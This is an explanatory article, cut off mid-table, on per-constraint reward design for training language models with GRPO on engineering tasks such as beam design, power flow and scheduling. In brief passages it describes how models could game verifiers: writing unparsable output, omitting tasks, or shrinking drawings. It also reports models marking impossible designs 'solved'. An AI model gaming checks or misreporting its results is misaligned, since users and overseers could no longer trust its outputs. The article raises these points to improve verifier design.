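# Separate rewards for each constraint when training language models on engineering tasks

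## Hard constraints, rewards and how GRPO learns

An engineering answer, such as a beam design or a schedule for a set of generators, has to satisfy many requirements at once, and breaking one can make the whole answer useless. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying answers and receiving rewards, usually scores such an answer with a single number. Reward decomposition by constraint instead gives each requirement its own reward signal before any step combines the signals into one number. Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) proposed using it to train language models as future work in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, a study of power-grid optimisation.

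### A beam with three limits

A small design problem can introduce the terms. Simon Fraser University's *Cantilever Beam Functions* describes a standard test problem in which a beam 100 inches long carries a vertical load of about 1,000 pounds and a horizontal load of about 500 pounds. The designer chooses the width w and the thickness t of the cross-section. The stress must not exceed the material's yield stress, about 40,000 pounds per square inch (psi), and the free end must not move by more than 2.2535 inches. The original problem treats the loads and material properties as random, but this example fixes them at their averages. For illustration, this example also limits the beam's weight to 250 pounds, assuming steel that weighs 0.284 pounds per cubic inch.

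With vertical load Y, horizontal load X, length L and stiffness E (29 million psi), *Uniform Maximum Projection Designs for Computer Experiments* (2026) gives the two formulas that a checker needs:

stress = 600Y/(wt²) + 600X/(w²t)

deflection = 4L³/(Ewt) × √((Y/t²)² + (X/w²)²)

Suppose a language model answers the same request four times.

| Answer | Width × thickness (in) | Stress (limit 40,000 psi) | Deflection (limit 2.2535 in) | Mass (limit 250 lb) | Limits satisfied |
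|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 × 4.0 | 37,500 | 2.41 | 227.2 | 2 of 3 |
| B | 2.5 × 3.5 | 33,306 | 1.80 | 248.5 | 3 of 3 |
| C | 3.0 × 4.0 | 20,833 | 0.96 | 340.8 | 2 of 3 |
| D | 2.0 × 3.0 | 58,333 | 3.84 | 170.4 | 1 of 3 |

Each limit is a hard constraint, which means that an answer that violates it is unusable, however good the rest is. A low price would be a soft constraint, because a buyer can trade it against other things. An answer is feasible if it satisfies every hard constraint, so only B is feasible. A is strong and light enough, but it sags too far.

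The residual is the size of one constraint's violation. Simon Fraser University's page divides each quantity by its limit and subtracts one, so a negative value means a safe design. Keeping only the positive part gives a residual of 0.07 for A's deflection, 0.36 for C's mass, and 0.46 and 0.71 for D's stress and deflection. This scaling makes violations measured in psi, inches and pounds comparable. Residuals can be much larger: a metal bracket in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026) exceeded its allowable stress by 261% and its deflection limit by 331%. Where the constraint is an equation, such as a balance of forces, the residual is the difference between the two sides, and the checker needs a small tolerance because rounded numbers rarely balance exactly.

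Two rates summarise a set of answers, and they can differ widely. The feasibility rate is the share of answers that are feasible, here one in four (25%). The constraint satisfaction rate is the share of individual checks passed, here eight of twelve (67%). Answers that the checker cannot parse count as failures, because otherwise a model could improve its average by writing unreadable output for the hard problems.

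The gap widens when one kind of constraint dominates the count. *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses a beam of 25 segments, with a stress limit on each segment and one limit on how far the tip moves. If a model produced only designs that met every stress limit but sagged too far at the tip, each design would pass 25 of the 26 checks. The model would have a constraint satisfaction rate of 96% and a feasibility rate of zero.

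### Rewards from a verifier

A verifier is a program that checks whether an answer meets the constraints. For the small beam, it is a few lines of arithmetic. For an irregularly shaped bracket, it may be a finite-element simulation, which divides the part into small pieces and computes the stress in each.

A model's own report that a design works cannot replace an independent check. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models beam loads and disk speeds at known percentages above or below the point of collapse. A model could recognise an impossible design when asked only whether it was feasible, then accept the same design and mark it "solved" when asked for a full answer. When asked only about feasibility, two of the models, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, rejected every impossible new design and no feasible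 ones. The failure is therefore not simply an inability to judge feasibility, and a training pipeline that relied on the status field would reward unusable designs.

Reinforcement learning from a verifier differs from the older practice of learning from human preferences mainly in the source of the reward. In the older practice, developers train a separate reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and the language model then learns to score well with it (see the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024). Mathematics and programming allow a stronger signal because a program can compare the final answer with the correct one or run the code against its tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) adds a third kind of verifiable reward, which checks constraints on the output. Its examples are formatting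 rules, but limits on stress and mass fit the same description.

Engineering verifiers are already used in training. *BeamPERL* (Hage and Buehler, 2026) used a symbolic solver to compute the support forces for 189 beam configurations, and gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model its accuracy reward for matching them. First-attempt success improved by 66.7% over the base model. The trained model handled additional loads but failed when the supports moved, even though the same equilibrium equations apply. Longer training made it less robust while the reward held steady. An exact verifier therefore guarantees a correct reward on the training problems, but it doesn't guarantee that the model learns the physics in general.

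That task had one right answer per problem, but a design task usually has many. For example, plenty of cross-sections near B would also work. The verifier therefore has to check the constraints directly.

### The GRPO advantage, worked by hand

The usual algorithm for turning rewards into changes in the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the de facto choice for training with verifiable rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced GRPO as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, then compares each answer's reward with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and instead samples a group of answers, called rollouts, to the same prompt and compares their rewards with one another. *DeepSeekMath* used 64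 rollouts per question.

The advantage measures how much better or worse than its group a rollout scored:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clip removes the incentive to change any token's probability too far in one step, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. In the basic version, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so the update doesn't distinguish the sensible width from the poor thickness.

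If the four beams form one group and the reward is pass-or-fail, with 1 for a feasible answer and 0 otherwise, the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. B's advantage is (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and the other three each get (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

A and D both get an advantage of −0.58, so the update pushes the model away from both equally strongly, even though A missed one limit by 7% and D missed two limits by 46% and 71%.

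Mroueh derives the general form, in which a group with a share p of successes gives each success an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure −√(p/(1 − p)). If one answer in a group of eight succeeds, it gets +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare success strongly, but only if the group contains one.

Suppose B had not been sampled and all four rewards were 0. Every reward equals the mean, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantage to zero in that case. Others add a tiny constant to the denominator, with the same result. Either way, the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. A group in which every answer is feasible also contributes nothing, though the missing signal matters less there.

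Such groups are common even in mathematics, where a problem has one answer to get right. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* that 28–45% of training batches collapsed in this way, for models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and that the collapse was not visible in ordinary loss and accuracy curves. Across 245 training configurations, the collapse rate early in training accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. The configurations also differed in model size and problem difficulty, which affect accuracy directly, so wasted groups do not explain all of that 62%.

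*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) examined only problems on which every rollout fails. Across checkpoints of two GRPO variants, relative performance tended to be lower when the share of these problems was higher (correlation −0.86). The direction of causation is uncertain here too, because a weaker model also fails every rollout on more problems.

### Why feasible answers become scarce

Hard constraints make the all-zero group more likely, because probabilities multiply. Suppose a task has 16 independent constraints and a model satisfies each of them 80% of the time. One answer satisfies all 16 with probability 0.8¹⁶, about 2.8%. A group of eight contains at least one feasible answer with probability 1 − (1 − 0.028)⁸, about 20%, so about four groups in five yield no update from a pass-or-fail reward.

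| Independent constraints | Constraint satisfaction rate | Feasibility rate | Groups of eight with a feasible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 41% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 80% | 17% | 77% |
| 16 | 80% | 2.8% | 20% |
| 32 | 80% | 0.08% | 0.6% |

The model is equally competent at each constraint in every row. What changes is how often GRPO gets anything to compare.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) gives the exact probability that a group of g independent rollouts carries no signal as (1 − p)ᵍ + pᵍ, where p is the success rate. With groups of eight, more than half carry no signal once p falls below 8.3%. If there are 16 independent constraints and the model satisfies each at the same rate, that rate must be about 86% for p to reach 8.3%, and about 96% for half the answers to be feasible.

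In their experiments on programming problems with a pass-or-fail reward, one run of a 3-billion-parameter model fell below the line. Its success rate fell from 18.7% at the start of reinforcement learning to 8.5% by step 50 and 2.0% by step 200. At a 2.0% success rate, the formula gives an 85% share of silent groups. The best-performing version of the same model stayed between 27.6% and 33.5%. Aphale and Liu trace the fall to a loss of variety in the model's answers after too much imitation training, so the silent groups were part of a cycle but did not start it.

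Larger groups help but require more computation. At a feasibility rate of 2.8%, a group needs about 25 rollouts for an even chance of at least one feasible answer. The 64 rollouts of *DeepSeekMath* would raise that chance to about 84%, but they require eight times the sampling and checking of a group of eight, which may be impractical when each check is a simulation. Aphale and Liu also find that doubling the group size only about halves the threshold.

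He and colleagues try a repair that needs less computation. They add artificial reward values to a group whose rewards are all equal, so that the standard deviation is no longer zero, and report gains of 4 to 6 percentage points over GRPO on mathematics. But when every beam in the group is infeasible, all the real rollouts still have reward 0, so they get the same negative advantage whether the beam nearly meets the constraints or collapses.

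The scarcity calculation is weak because it assumes the constraints are independent. A thicker beam has less stress and less deflection, so those two constraints tend to pass or fail together, which makes feasible answers more common than the product suggests. A thicker beam is also heavier, so it is more likely to exceed a weight limit, which makes feasible answers less common. With 16 constraints each met 80% of the time, the true feasibility rate could be anywhere from zero to 80%. The calculation is only a rough guide to the effect of adding constraints, so practitioners should measure their own model's feasibility rate before choosing a reward.

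### Three meanings of decomposition

Researchers who trained agents for games and control tasks in the 2000s and 2010s were already splitting rewards into parts. They estimated the value of each part separately and added the estimates to choose an action. For a language model trained with GRPO, "decomposition" can refer to three different changes to the usual procedure. *APO* (2025) describes a common version of that procedure, in which a reward for correct formatting is multiplied by a fixed weight and added to a reward for a correct answer. GRPO then standardises the sum as a single number.

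With separate rewards, the verifier returns one score per constraint. If a second copy of D replaces B in the group of beams, all four designs fail, and a pass-or-fail reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from. If each satisfied limit earns one point, the totals for A, C, D and D are 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO then favours A and C, the better designs, though neither is feasible. The reward designer also has to decide what counts as one constraint. In the beam of 25 segments, one point per check would give stress 25 times the weight of deflection. *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization* instead combines the 25 stress checks into one smooth approximation of the worst of them, which gives stress and deflection equal weight but no longer shows which segment failed.

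Normalising constraints separately means standardising each constraint's scores within the group before adding them, instead of standardising the sum.

Weighting constraints separately means giving each one its own coefficient. The developer can fix these coefficients in advance or use a rule that automatically raises a constraint's coefficient while the model violates it too often. Doubling the weight on mass in the last example changes the totals to 3, 2, 2 and 2. The overweight beam C now scores the same as D, and only A keeps a positive advantage.

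A training run can use any one of these changes without the other two. For example, it can score 16 constraints separately but give GRPO only their plain average, so GRPO receives no information about which constraint failed.

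## Finding out which constraints the model violates

Before splitting a reward by constraint, a practitioner should measure how often the model violates each one. GRPO learns only from differences between rollouts, so a constraint provides no training signal if every rollout satisfies it, or if its check is pass-or-fail and every rollout fails. In the power-grid study by Bernier and colleagues, one overall score hid both cases.

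### The optimal power flow study

Optimal power flow is the problem of deciding how much each generator in a grid should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost, within physical and operating limits. Bernier and colleagues gave language models a text description of a grid's generators, loads, lines and buses (the points where the other components connect). The models had to return each generator's output and each bus's voltage in a fixed JSON format, without calling a solver.

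The problems came from *OPFData* (Lovett, Zgubič and colleagues, 2024), a public dataset of 300,000 solved problems for each of several standard grids. Each problem multiplies every load in a base case by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. Bernier and colleagues used the grids with 14, 30 and 118 buses and ran 1,000 test queries per experiment. They also used a harder set, called N−1, in which one component of the grid is missing.

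They tested models with 8 billion and about 32 billion parameters. They trained Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Qwen 2.5 with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct solutions. They used GRPO to train two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models, versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 distilled from DeepSeek R1. They also tested QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, without training it further.

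The checker tested three types of constraint:

- Generator limits: each generator's active power, the part that does useful work, must lie between a minimum and a maximum.
- Voltage limits: the voltage at each bus must lie between a minimum and a maximum.
- Power balance: at each bus, generation minus demand must equal the power that flows out through the lines.

A model can meet the limits one number at a time. If a bus allows voltages from 0.9 to 1.1 times the nominal value, as in the study's example prompt, then writing 1.0 passes the check. Power balance ties each bus to its neighbours. In its standard form, the active power leaving bus i is

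Pᵢ = Vᵢ × Σₖ Vₖ (Gᵢₖ cos(θᵢ − θₖ) + Bᵢₖ sin(θᵢ − θₖ))

where V and θ are the size and angle of each voltage, and G and B describe the lines. A similar equation gives the reactive power Q, which supports the voltage but does no useful work. The residuals ΔP and ΔQ are the differences between these flows and generation minus demand, and a bus passes if √(ΔP² + ΔQ²) is no larger than a tolerance ε.

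Bernier and colleagues do not give the value of ε, although the pass rate depends on it. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026), no prediction from neural networks built for this problem met tolerances of one in a million. That evaluation also covers limits on how much power each line can carry. The three checks above leave these limits out, so an answer could pass all three and still overload a line.

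The GRPO reward had two parts. The first was 0.5 for a well-formed answer and 0 for an unparsable one. The second was the fraction of individual checks passed.

### Results by constraint

The table shows how the two models trained with GRPO performed on the standard problems. The last column combines the three pass rates, weighted by the number of checks of each type.

| Model | Grid | Stage | Generator limits | Voltage limits | Power balance | All checks |
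|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based | 14 buses | Before GRPO | 99.9% | 98.4% | 3.94% | 58.6% |
| Llama-based | 14 buses | After GRPO | 100% | 99.9% | 1.37% | 58.1% |
| Llama-based | 30 buses | Before GRPO | 100% | 99.3% | 10.6% | 59.0% |
| Llama-based | 30 buses | After GRPO | 100% | 99.6% | 24.6% | 65.5% |
| Qwen-based | 14 buses | Before GRPO | 100% | 98.7% | 7.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen-based | 14 buses | After GRPO | 100% | 99.6% | 6.25% | 60.1% |
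| Qwen-based | 30 buses | Before GRPO | 100% | 98.9% | 11.7% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-based | 30 buses | After GRPO | 100% | 99.5% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

The models nearly always met the generator and voltage limits, even before training. Almost all the failures were violations of power balance. GRPO more than doubled how often the Llama-based model balanced power on the 30-bus grid, but cut it by about two-thirds on the 14-bus grid. The Qwen-based model's rate barely changed on either grid. The tables don't show how much results varied across repeated training runs, so chance may explain part of these differences.

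On the N−1 problems, the trained Llama-based model satisfied 17.8% of balance equations on the 30-bus grid and 0.83% on the 14-bus grid. The per-constraint results include no N−1 figures from before GRPO, so they don't show how much the training contributed.

Even the best result is far from usable. Bernier and colleagues do not report a feasibility rate, but the balance rate gives an upper bound. A feasible answer satisfies every balance equation, so the share of feasible answers cannot exceed the average share of equations satisfied. After GRPO, between 0% and 24.6% of the Llama-based model's parsable answers were feasible on the 30-bus grid, and between 0% and 1.37% on the 14-bus grid.

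### Why the overall score stays near 58%

Bernier and colleagues found that the constraint satisfaction rate stayed around 55–60% for nearly every model, whatever its size or training. They attributed this plateau to the balance equations, which make up about 40% of the checks and which the models nearly always failed. A model that fails all of them can satisfy at most about 60% of the checks.

Lovett and colleagues list 14 buses and 5 generators for the smallest grid. There are therefore 33 checks on each answer, of which 14 are for balance, 14 for voltage and 5 for generators. An answer that meets every limit but satisfies none of the balance equations passes 19 of the 33, or 57.6%. A similar answer would pass 36 of 66 checks (54.5%) on the 30-bus grid, which has 6 generators, and 172 of 290 (59.3%) on the 118-bus grid, which has 54.

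The reported results confirm these counts. On the 14-bus grid, the fine-tuned Llama model met 100% of generator limits, 99.9% of voltage limits and 0.609% of balance equations. That is 19.07 of 33 checks, or 57.8%, which matches the study's overall score. The same calculation reproduces the scores of all three fine-tuned models on both smaller grids.

On the 118-bus grid, the two fine-tuned models that produced parsable answers scored 57.2% and 55.6%. Both scores are below 59.3%, so the models' answers must also have broken limits, on average at least six per answer for the first model and at least ten for the second.

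Because most of the score is fixed, a large change in the share of power balance equations satisfied has only a small effect on it. The fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model scored 58.2% on the 14-bus grid with worked examples in its prompt and 64.7% without them. It satisfied 1.41% of the balance equations with examples and must have satisfied at least 17% without them, because the limits can contribute no more than 19 checks. The balance rate therefore rose at least twelvefold while the overall score rose by 6.5 points, even though fewer of the answers were parsable without examples (79% against 94%).

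The experiment with a more detailed prompt is similar. Bernier and colleagues concluded that the new prompt had "virtually no impact", and three of their four comparisons support that. In the fourth, Qwen3's score on the 30-bus grid rose from 54.7% to 60.4%. That score requires at least 13% of the balance equations to hold, which is about as high a share as the Qwen-based model reached on that grid after GRPO.

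The breakdown also qualifies the finding that reasoning models do no better than ordinary ones. Both 8-billion-parameter reasoning models satisfied more balance equations than the models they derive from, but the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model did not. On the 30-bus grid, for example, the Llama-based reasoning model satisfied 10.6% before GRPO, compared with 0.217% for ordinary Llama 3.1.

### What GRPO could learn from this reward

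Suppose every rollout for a 14-bus problem is parsable and meets all 19 limits. If b is the number of balance equations that a rollout satisfies, its reward is

reward = 0.5 + (19 + b)/33

The 0.5 and the 19/33 are the same for every rollout, so subtracting the group's mean removes them. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the 33, which leaves

advantage = (b − mean of b) ÷ standard deviation of b

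GRPO would compute the same advantages if the reward were just b. Separate rewards for the generator and voltage limits would therefore have no effect, because their advantage is zero whether they are scored separately or as part of the total. Scoring the 14 balance checks separately and then adding the scores wouldn't help either, since the sum is still b.

The reward doesn't measure how far each balance equation is from holding. Suppose a bus needs 50 megawatts and the tolerance is half a megawatt. One answer's voltages deliver 49 megawatts and another's deliver 5. Both fail the check and get the same reward, so GRPO doesn't reinforce the first more than the second. A graded score would give the first a higher reward.

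*PowerAtlas* (2026), a later paper on scheduling electricity use for data centres, measures the size of violations in megawatt-hours. Training reduced the average violation by 89–98% for three language models, but the averages were still 189 to 217 megawatt-hours, so many schedules remained unusable. A pass-or-fail count could have missed most of the improvement.

The cancellation is exact only when the other checks give every rollout the same score, and the formatting check often doesn't. Suppose four rollouts meet every limit, but one satisfies a single bus balance equation and the others satisfy none. As with the one feasible beam in four, the better rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If one of those three is instead unparsable and gets a reward of 0, its advantage becomes −1.73, the better rollout gets +0.62 and the other two get +0.56. The formatting failure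 shrinks the better rollout's lead over those two from 2.31 to about 0.06, so satisfying the balance equation is barely rewarded.

This may help to explain the worse result on the 14-bus grid. After GRPO, the Llama-based model satisfied fewer balance equations, but better voltages partly offset the loss, and the average reward of a parsable answer fell by only about 0.004. A parsable answer received about 1.08 more than an unparsable one, so raising the share of parsable answers by half a percentage point would have increased the average reward even as the power balance got worse. Bernier and colleagues found that GRPO made more answers parsable, but they did not test whether this caused the fall in the balance rate.

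The larger grid may instead have given GRPO more variation between rollouts to learn from. Before training, the Llama-based model satisfied about 3.2 balance equations per answer on the 30-bus grid and 0.55 on the 14-bus grid, so its rollouts probably differed more on the larger one. But the Qwen-based model started with 3.5 per answer on the 30-bus grid and hardly improved, so the starting rate cannot be the whole explanation.

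Bernier and colleagues end by calling for "richer reward signals that decompose individual constraint violations", but they did not train a model with such signals. The derivation above shows that their reward already counted individual checks, so the useful addition for this task would be the size of each balance violation.

### Unparsable answers and arithmetic without tools

Bernier and colleagues left unparsable answers out of the constraint scores, which limits what these figures can show. On the 118-bus grid, none of the fine-tuned Llama model's answers could be parsed, and only 38.3% of Qwen3's could. Qwen3's score of 57.2% therefore covers little more than a third of its answers. If the rest counted as failing every check, the score would be about 22%. The exclusion also makes scores from before and after GRPO harder to compare. Training made more answers parsable, so the later scores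 include some answers that the earlier ones would have left out.

The other limitation is that the models had no tools. Solvers find the answer by repeatedly working through large systems of equations, and a small rounding error in one step can grow in the next. Bernier and colleagues doubt that a language model can do these calculations internally, and suspect that it guesses values that resemble familiar solutions. They acknowledge that the task partly tests calculation, and that a model might do better to write the equations as code and leave the arithmetic to a solver.

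The models may be guessing a typical solution instead of calculating one. Every problem for a grid starts from the same base case and changes each load by at most 20%, so solutions probably resemble one another. Supervised fine-tuning brought the predicted values closer to the correct ones, but no fine-tuned model satisfied more than 4.22% of the balance equations in the per-constraint results. A model that had learned a typical solution would produce this pattern. If the models can't do the calculation, a better reward may achieve little. Only a controlled experiment can determine whether the obstacle is a weak reward signal or an inability to calculate.

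Current models are much better at engineering arithmetic. When Yang and Wang asked their 12 models in a separate question for the load at which a beam collapses or the speed at which a disk bursts, the least accurate model had a median error of 0.014%. Giving Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 a Python tool did not detectably change how often they rejected impossible designs. In 22 of the 28 cases where Opus 5 wrongly accepted a design with the tool available, its code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

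These results show that a model can calculate correctly without its answer satisfying the constraint, so a practitioner should measure the two separately. The results may not hold for power grids, because a collapse load is one number, whereas a 14-bus answer contains 38 numbers that must be consistent with one another.

### Failure profiles in scheduling and resource allocation

Two benchmarks, from August 2025 and February 2026, break down the failures of the leading models of the time. Neither allowed the models to use a solver.

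*R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) tests nine models on scheduling tasks. Some problems contained only precedence rules, which require one task to finish before another starts. Others added periods when a resource is unavailable, earliest start times and deadlines, and pairs of tasks that must not overlap. The table covers five of the models. Its second column gives the feasibility rate on problems with all these constraints, and the columns after it show how each model's failures divide between constraint types. The remaining failures are mixed or malformed.

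| Model | Feasibility rate | Precedence | Resources | Time limits | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7% | 68.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% | 7.0% |
| o3 | 66.0% | 93.7% | 0.6% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4 | 48.7% | 38.5% | 8.7% | 3.1% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 42.9% | 6.1% | 3.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3.7% | 41.6% | 11.0% | 12.1% | 23.2% |

A separate reward for avoiding overlaps would address about half of Grok 4's failures and almost none of o3's. But shares of failures are a poor measure of how often a model violates a constraint. Precedence violations make up a larger share of GPT-5's failures than of Claude 4 Sonnet's, even though GPT-5 fails far less often. The share of all answers that violate each constraint is more useful for designing a reward.

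The constraints also interact. Grok 4 produced feasible schedules for 98.1% of the problems that had only precedence rules, yet precedence accounts for 38.5% of its failures overall. Testing a model on one constraint at a time would not have revealed this weakness. Jain and Wetter suggest future work should also measure how far a failed schedule is from being feasible.

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 200 problems from ten areas of operations research. GPT-5.2-pro had the highest feasibility rate, at 65.0%. The models' feasible answers averaged 89–96% of the best possible objective, so the main difficulty was meeting the constraints.

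The average feasibility rate ranged from 85.0% for choosing where to open facilities to 0.8% for assigning crews to tasks. Models with similar overall rates could fail on different problems. Claude Opus 4.6 produced feasible answers 49.0% of the time and o4-mini 50.5%, but on vehicle routing their rates were 10% and 75%.

The verifier recorded 4,314 violations, and the causes call for different remedies:

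- Project planning produced 1,412 violations, mostly because the models gave tasks too little time.
- Bin packing produced 691, mostly because the models referred to bins that did not exist.
- In vehicle routing, the most common violation was ignoring customers' delivery windows.
- In facility location, most violations were overspent budgets, often by a small margin.

A reward based on the size of the violation works when the model overspends a budget, but there is no obvious way to measure the size of the error when it chooses a bin that does not exist. An output format that accepts only the listed bins would prevent that error without any training.

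Violation counts can also exaggerate a single mistake. The 110 infeasible project plans contained about 13 violations each, mostly the same error repeated across tasks. A reward that counted each violation separately would weight that one error heavily. All six models made the error on nearly every project, so it would be sensible to inspect the prompt and the verifier before training. The two might, for example, differ on whether a task's last period counts as working time.

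Tso and colleagues counted unparsable answers as infeasible, which changes the order of two models in the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to return a usable answer on 13 of the 200 problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 on 5. Opus 4.5 leads by 50.5% to 49.0% with those failures included, but Opus 4.6 would lead by 52.4% to 51.8% if they were excluded.

### Results on newer models

Later models still perform unevenly across problem types. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,132 scheduling problems without tools. GPT-5.5 did best, with a feasibility rate of 55.9%. It solved all the hard job-shop problems, in which jobs compete for machines, but far fewer of the hard project-scheduling problems, in which tasks share limited resources. It solved 31% of the hard project-scheduling problems that offered several ways to carry out a task, and only 4% of those that fixed each task's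 duration and resource needs.

The profile also depends on how the problem is worded. On 470 of the problems, GPT-5.5's feasibility rate was 84.0% with a plain description and 61.5% after the researchers reordered the constraints, changed the names and rephrased the text. Measurements from one template may not carry over to training prompts with different wording. A model could also reduce its violations by leaving tasks out, so Sharma and Sharma report the share of required assignments each model produced.

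Access to a solver can greatly change how often a model's solutions are feasible. In *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026), the same two researchers compared direct answers with solver code on 300 of these problems. The share of feasible solutions rose from 4.7% to 56.7% when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote code, but fell from 57.0% to 53.3% when GPT-5.5 did. A practitioner should therefore measure violations in the setting where the model will be used.

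The most recent results come from *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani et al., 2026), which gave current models engineering software and a limited number of trial evaluations. Across 11 combinations of model and agent software, 70 of the 176 final submissions for open-ended design tasks were invalid. Gemini 4 Argon most often violated physical constraints (7 of 16 tasks). Muse Wonder had more trouble with geometry (7 tasks) and electrical requirements (6 tasks), and one configuration of GLM 5.3 Flash broke geometry rules on 14 tasks. Most configurations attempted each task only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

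These profiles probably understate some failures, because a design that fails an early check never reaches the simulation. A model with many geometry errors may also have undetected performance problems. For training, the verifier should run every check it can on each answer and record the rest as untested.

GPT-6 Astra submitted valid designs for all 16 tasks, but only two met their performance targets. If designs earned separate rewards for passing the validity checks and meeting the targets, a group of designs like these would differ only in the reward for the targets. The reward for validity would cancel out, as the reward for the voltage limits did on the power grid.

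## Scoring each constraint by the size of its violation

Unlike the reward in the power-grid study, a graded score can distinguish a bus that receives 49 of the 50 megawatts it needs from one that receives 5. To compute the score, the verifier measures the residual, divides it by a scale that makes different constraints comparable, and applies a curve that maps zero to a score of 1 and large values to scores near 0. The scale, the curve, and the way the scores are added up all affect what the model learns.

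### Putting residuals on a common scale

The beam example divided each residual by its limit. If a reward added the raw residuals instead, an excess stress of 5,000 psi would far outweigh an excess deflection of half an inch, even though the deflection is 22% over its limit and the stress only 12.5%.

A balance equation has no limit to divide by, so the designer can divide the mismatch by the demand at the bus instead. This gives 0.02 for the bus that receives 49 of 50 megawatts and 0.9 for the one that receives 5. At a bus with no demand, this would mean dividing by zero, so it is safer to divide by a fixed quantity there, such as the average demand across the grid.

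A third option is to estimate the scale during training, so nobody has to set it by hand. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), a robotics study, divides each violation by a running average of the largest violation of that constraint in each batch. With this method, a few extreme violations can make the scale so large that ordinary ones barely affect the score. The scale also shrinks as the model improves, so the same 10% overshoot is penalized more late in training than at the start.

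The measured size of a violation also depends on how the equation is written. Suppose a line's length d must be 5 and the model draws it with length 5.1. A checker that computes d − 5 finds a residual of 0.1, while one that computes d² − 25 finds 1.01, about ten times as much. *Internalizing Geometric Law* (Cabral, Pang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on geometric constructions with a solver called PyGeoX, which rewrites square roots as polynomials to make its equations smoother. Such a rewrite can change the score of a wrong answer without changing which answers are right.

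If a problem fixes no lengths, halving the size of a drawing halves its distance errors, so a model could raise its score by drawing everything smaller. Dividing distances by the overall size of the drawing would prevent this, but Cabral and colleagues do not describe doing so.

### Limits, equations and tolerances

PyGeoX handles four kinds of constraint, and each needs its own residual:

| Constraint | Residual |
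|---|---|
| E must equal 0 | the absolute value of E |
| G must be at least 0 | −G if G is negative, otherwise 0 |
| S must be greater than 0 | 0.0001 − S if S is below 0.0001, otherwise 0 |
| N must not equal 0 | 1 if N is within 0.0001 of zero, otherwise 0 |

When a design meets a limit, the residual for that limit has to be zero rather than negative. Beam C, the overweight one, has a stress 48% below its limit and a mass 36% above its limit. If spare strength counted as a negative residual, it would cancel the excess mass when the residuals were added, and the beam would look feasible.

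The "not equal" constraint remains pass-or-fail because two quantities can't be almost different in any useful sense. References to nonexistent bins, as in *ConstraintBench*, can't be usefully graded either. A reward can combine graded scores for some constraints with pass-or-fail scores for others.

An equation also needs a tolerance. PyGeoX accepts an answer if the sum of the squared residuals is below 0.001. If only one constraint is off, it can be off by as much as 0.032, but if 16 constraints are off by the same amount, each can be off by only 0.008. How precisely the model must meet one constraint therefore depends on how well it met the others. A separate tolerance for each constraint is easier to match to an engineering specification.

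The designer also has to decide whether the score keeps rising inside the tolerance. A function in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common*, part of a library for simulating robots, returns 1 anywhere within the permitted range and less than 1 outside it. The same function handles one-sided limits, by setting the other bound to infinity, and exact targets, by setting the two bounds equal. A setting called the margin controls how steeply the score falls outside the range, and a margin of zero makes the score pass-or-fail.

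A score that stays at 1 anywhere within the tolerance works well with GRPO. If every rollout in a group is feasible, they all score 1 and get an advantage of zero. If the score keeps rising inside the tolerance, the rollouts' scores differ slightly, and GRPO may turn these differences into full-sized advantages even though they don't matter to engineers.

### Curves that turn a residual into a score

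Cabral and colleagues use the exponential curve

score = exp(−r/T)

where r is the residual and T, the temperature, sets how forgiving the score is. At r = T the score is 0.37. They mention two alternatives, a Cauchy curve, 1/(1 + (r/γ)²), and a sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(k(r − τ))). The table compares the three, with T, γ and τ all set to 0.1 and k to 50.

| Residual | Exponential | Cauchy | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
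| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
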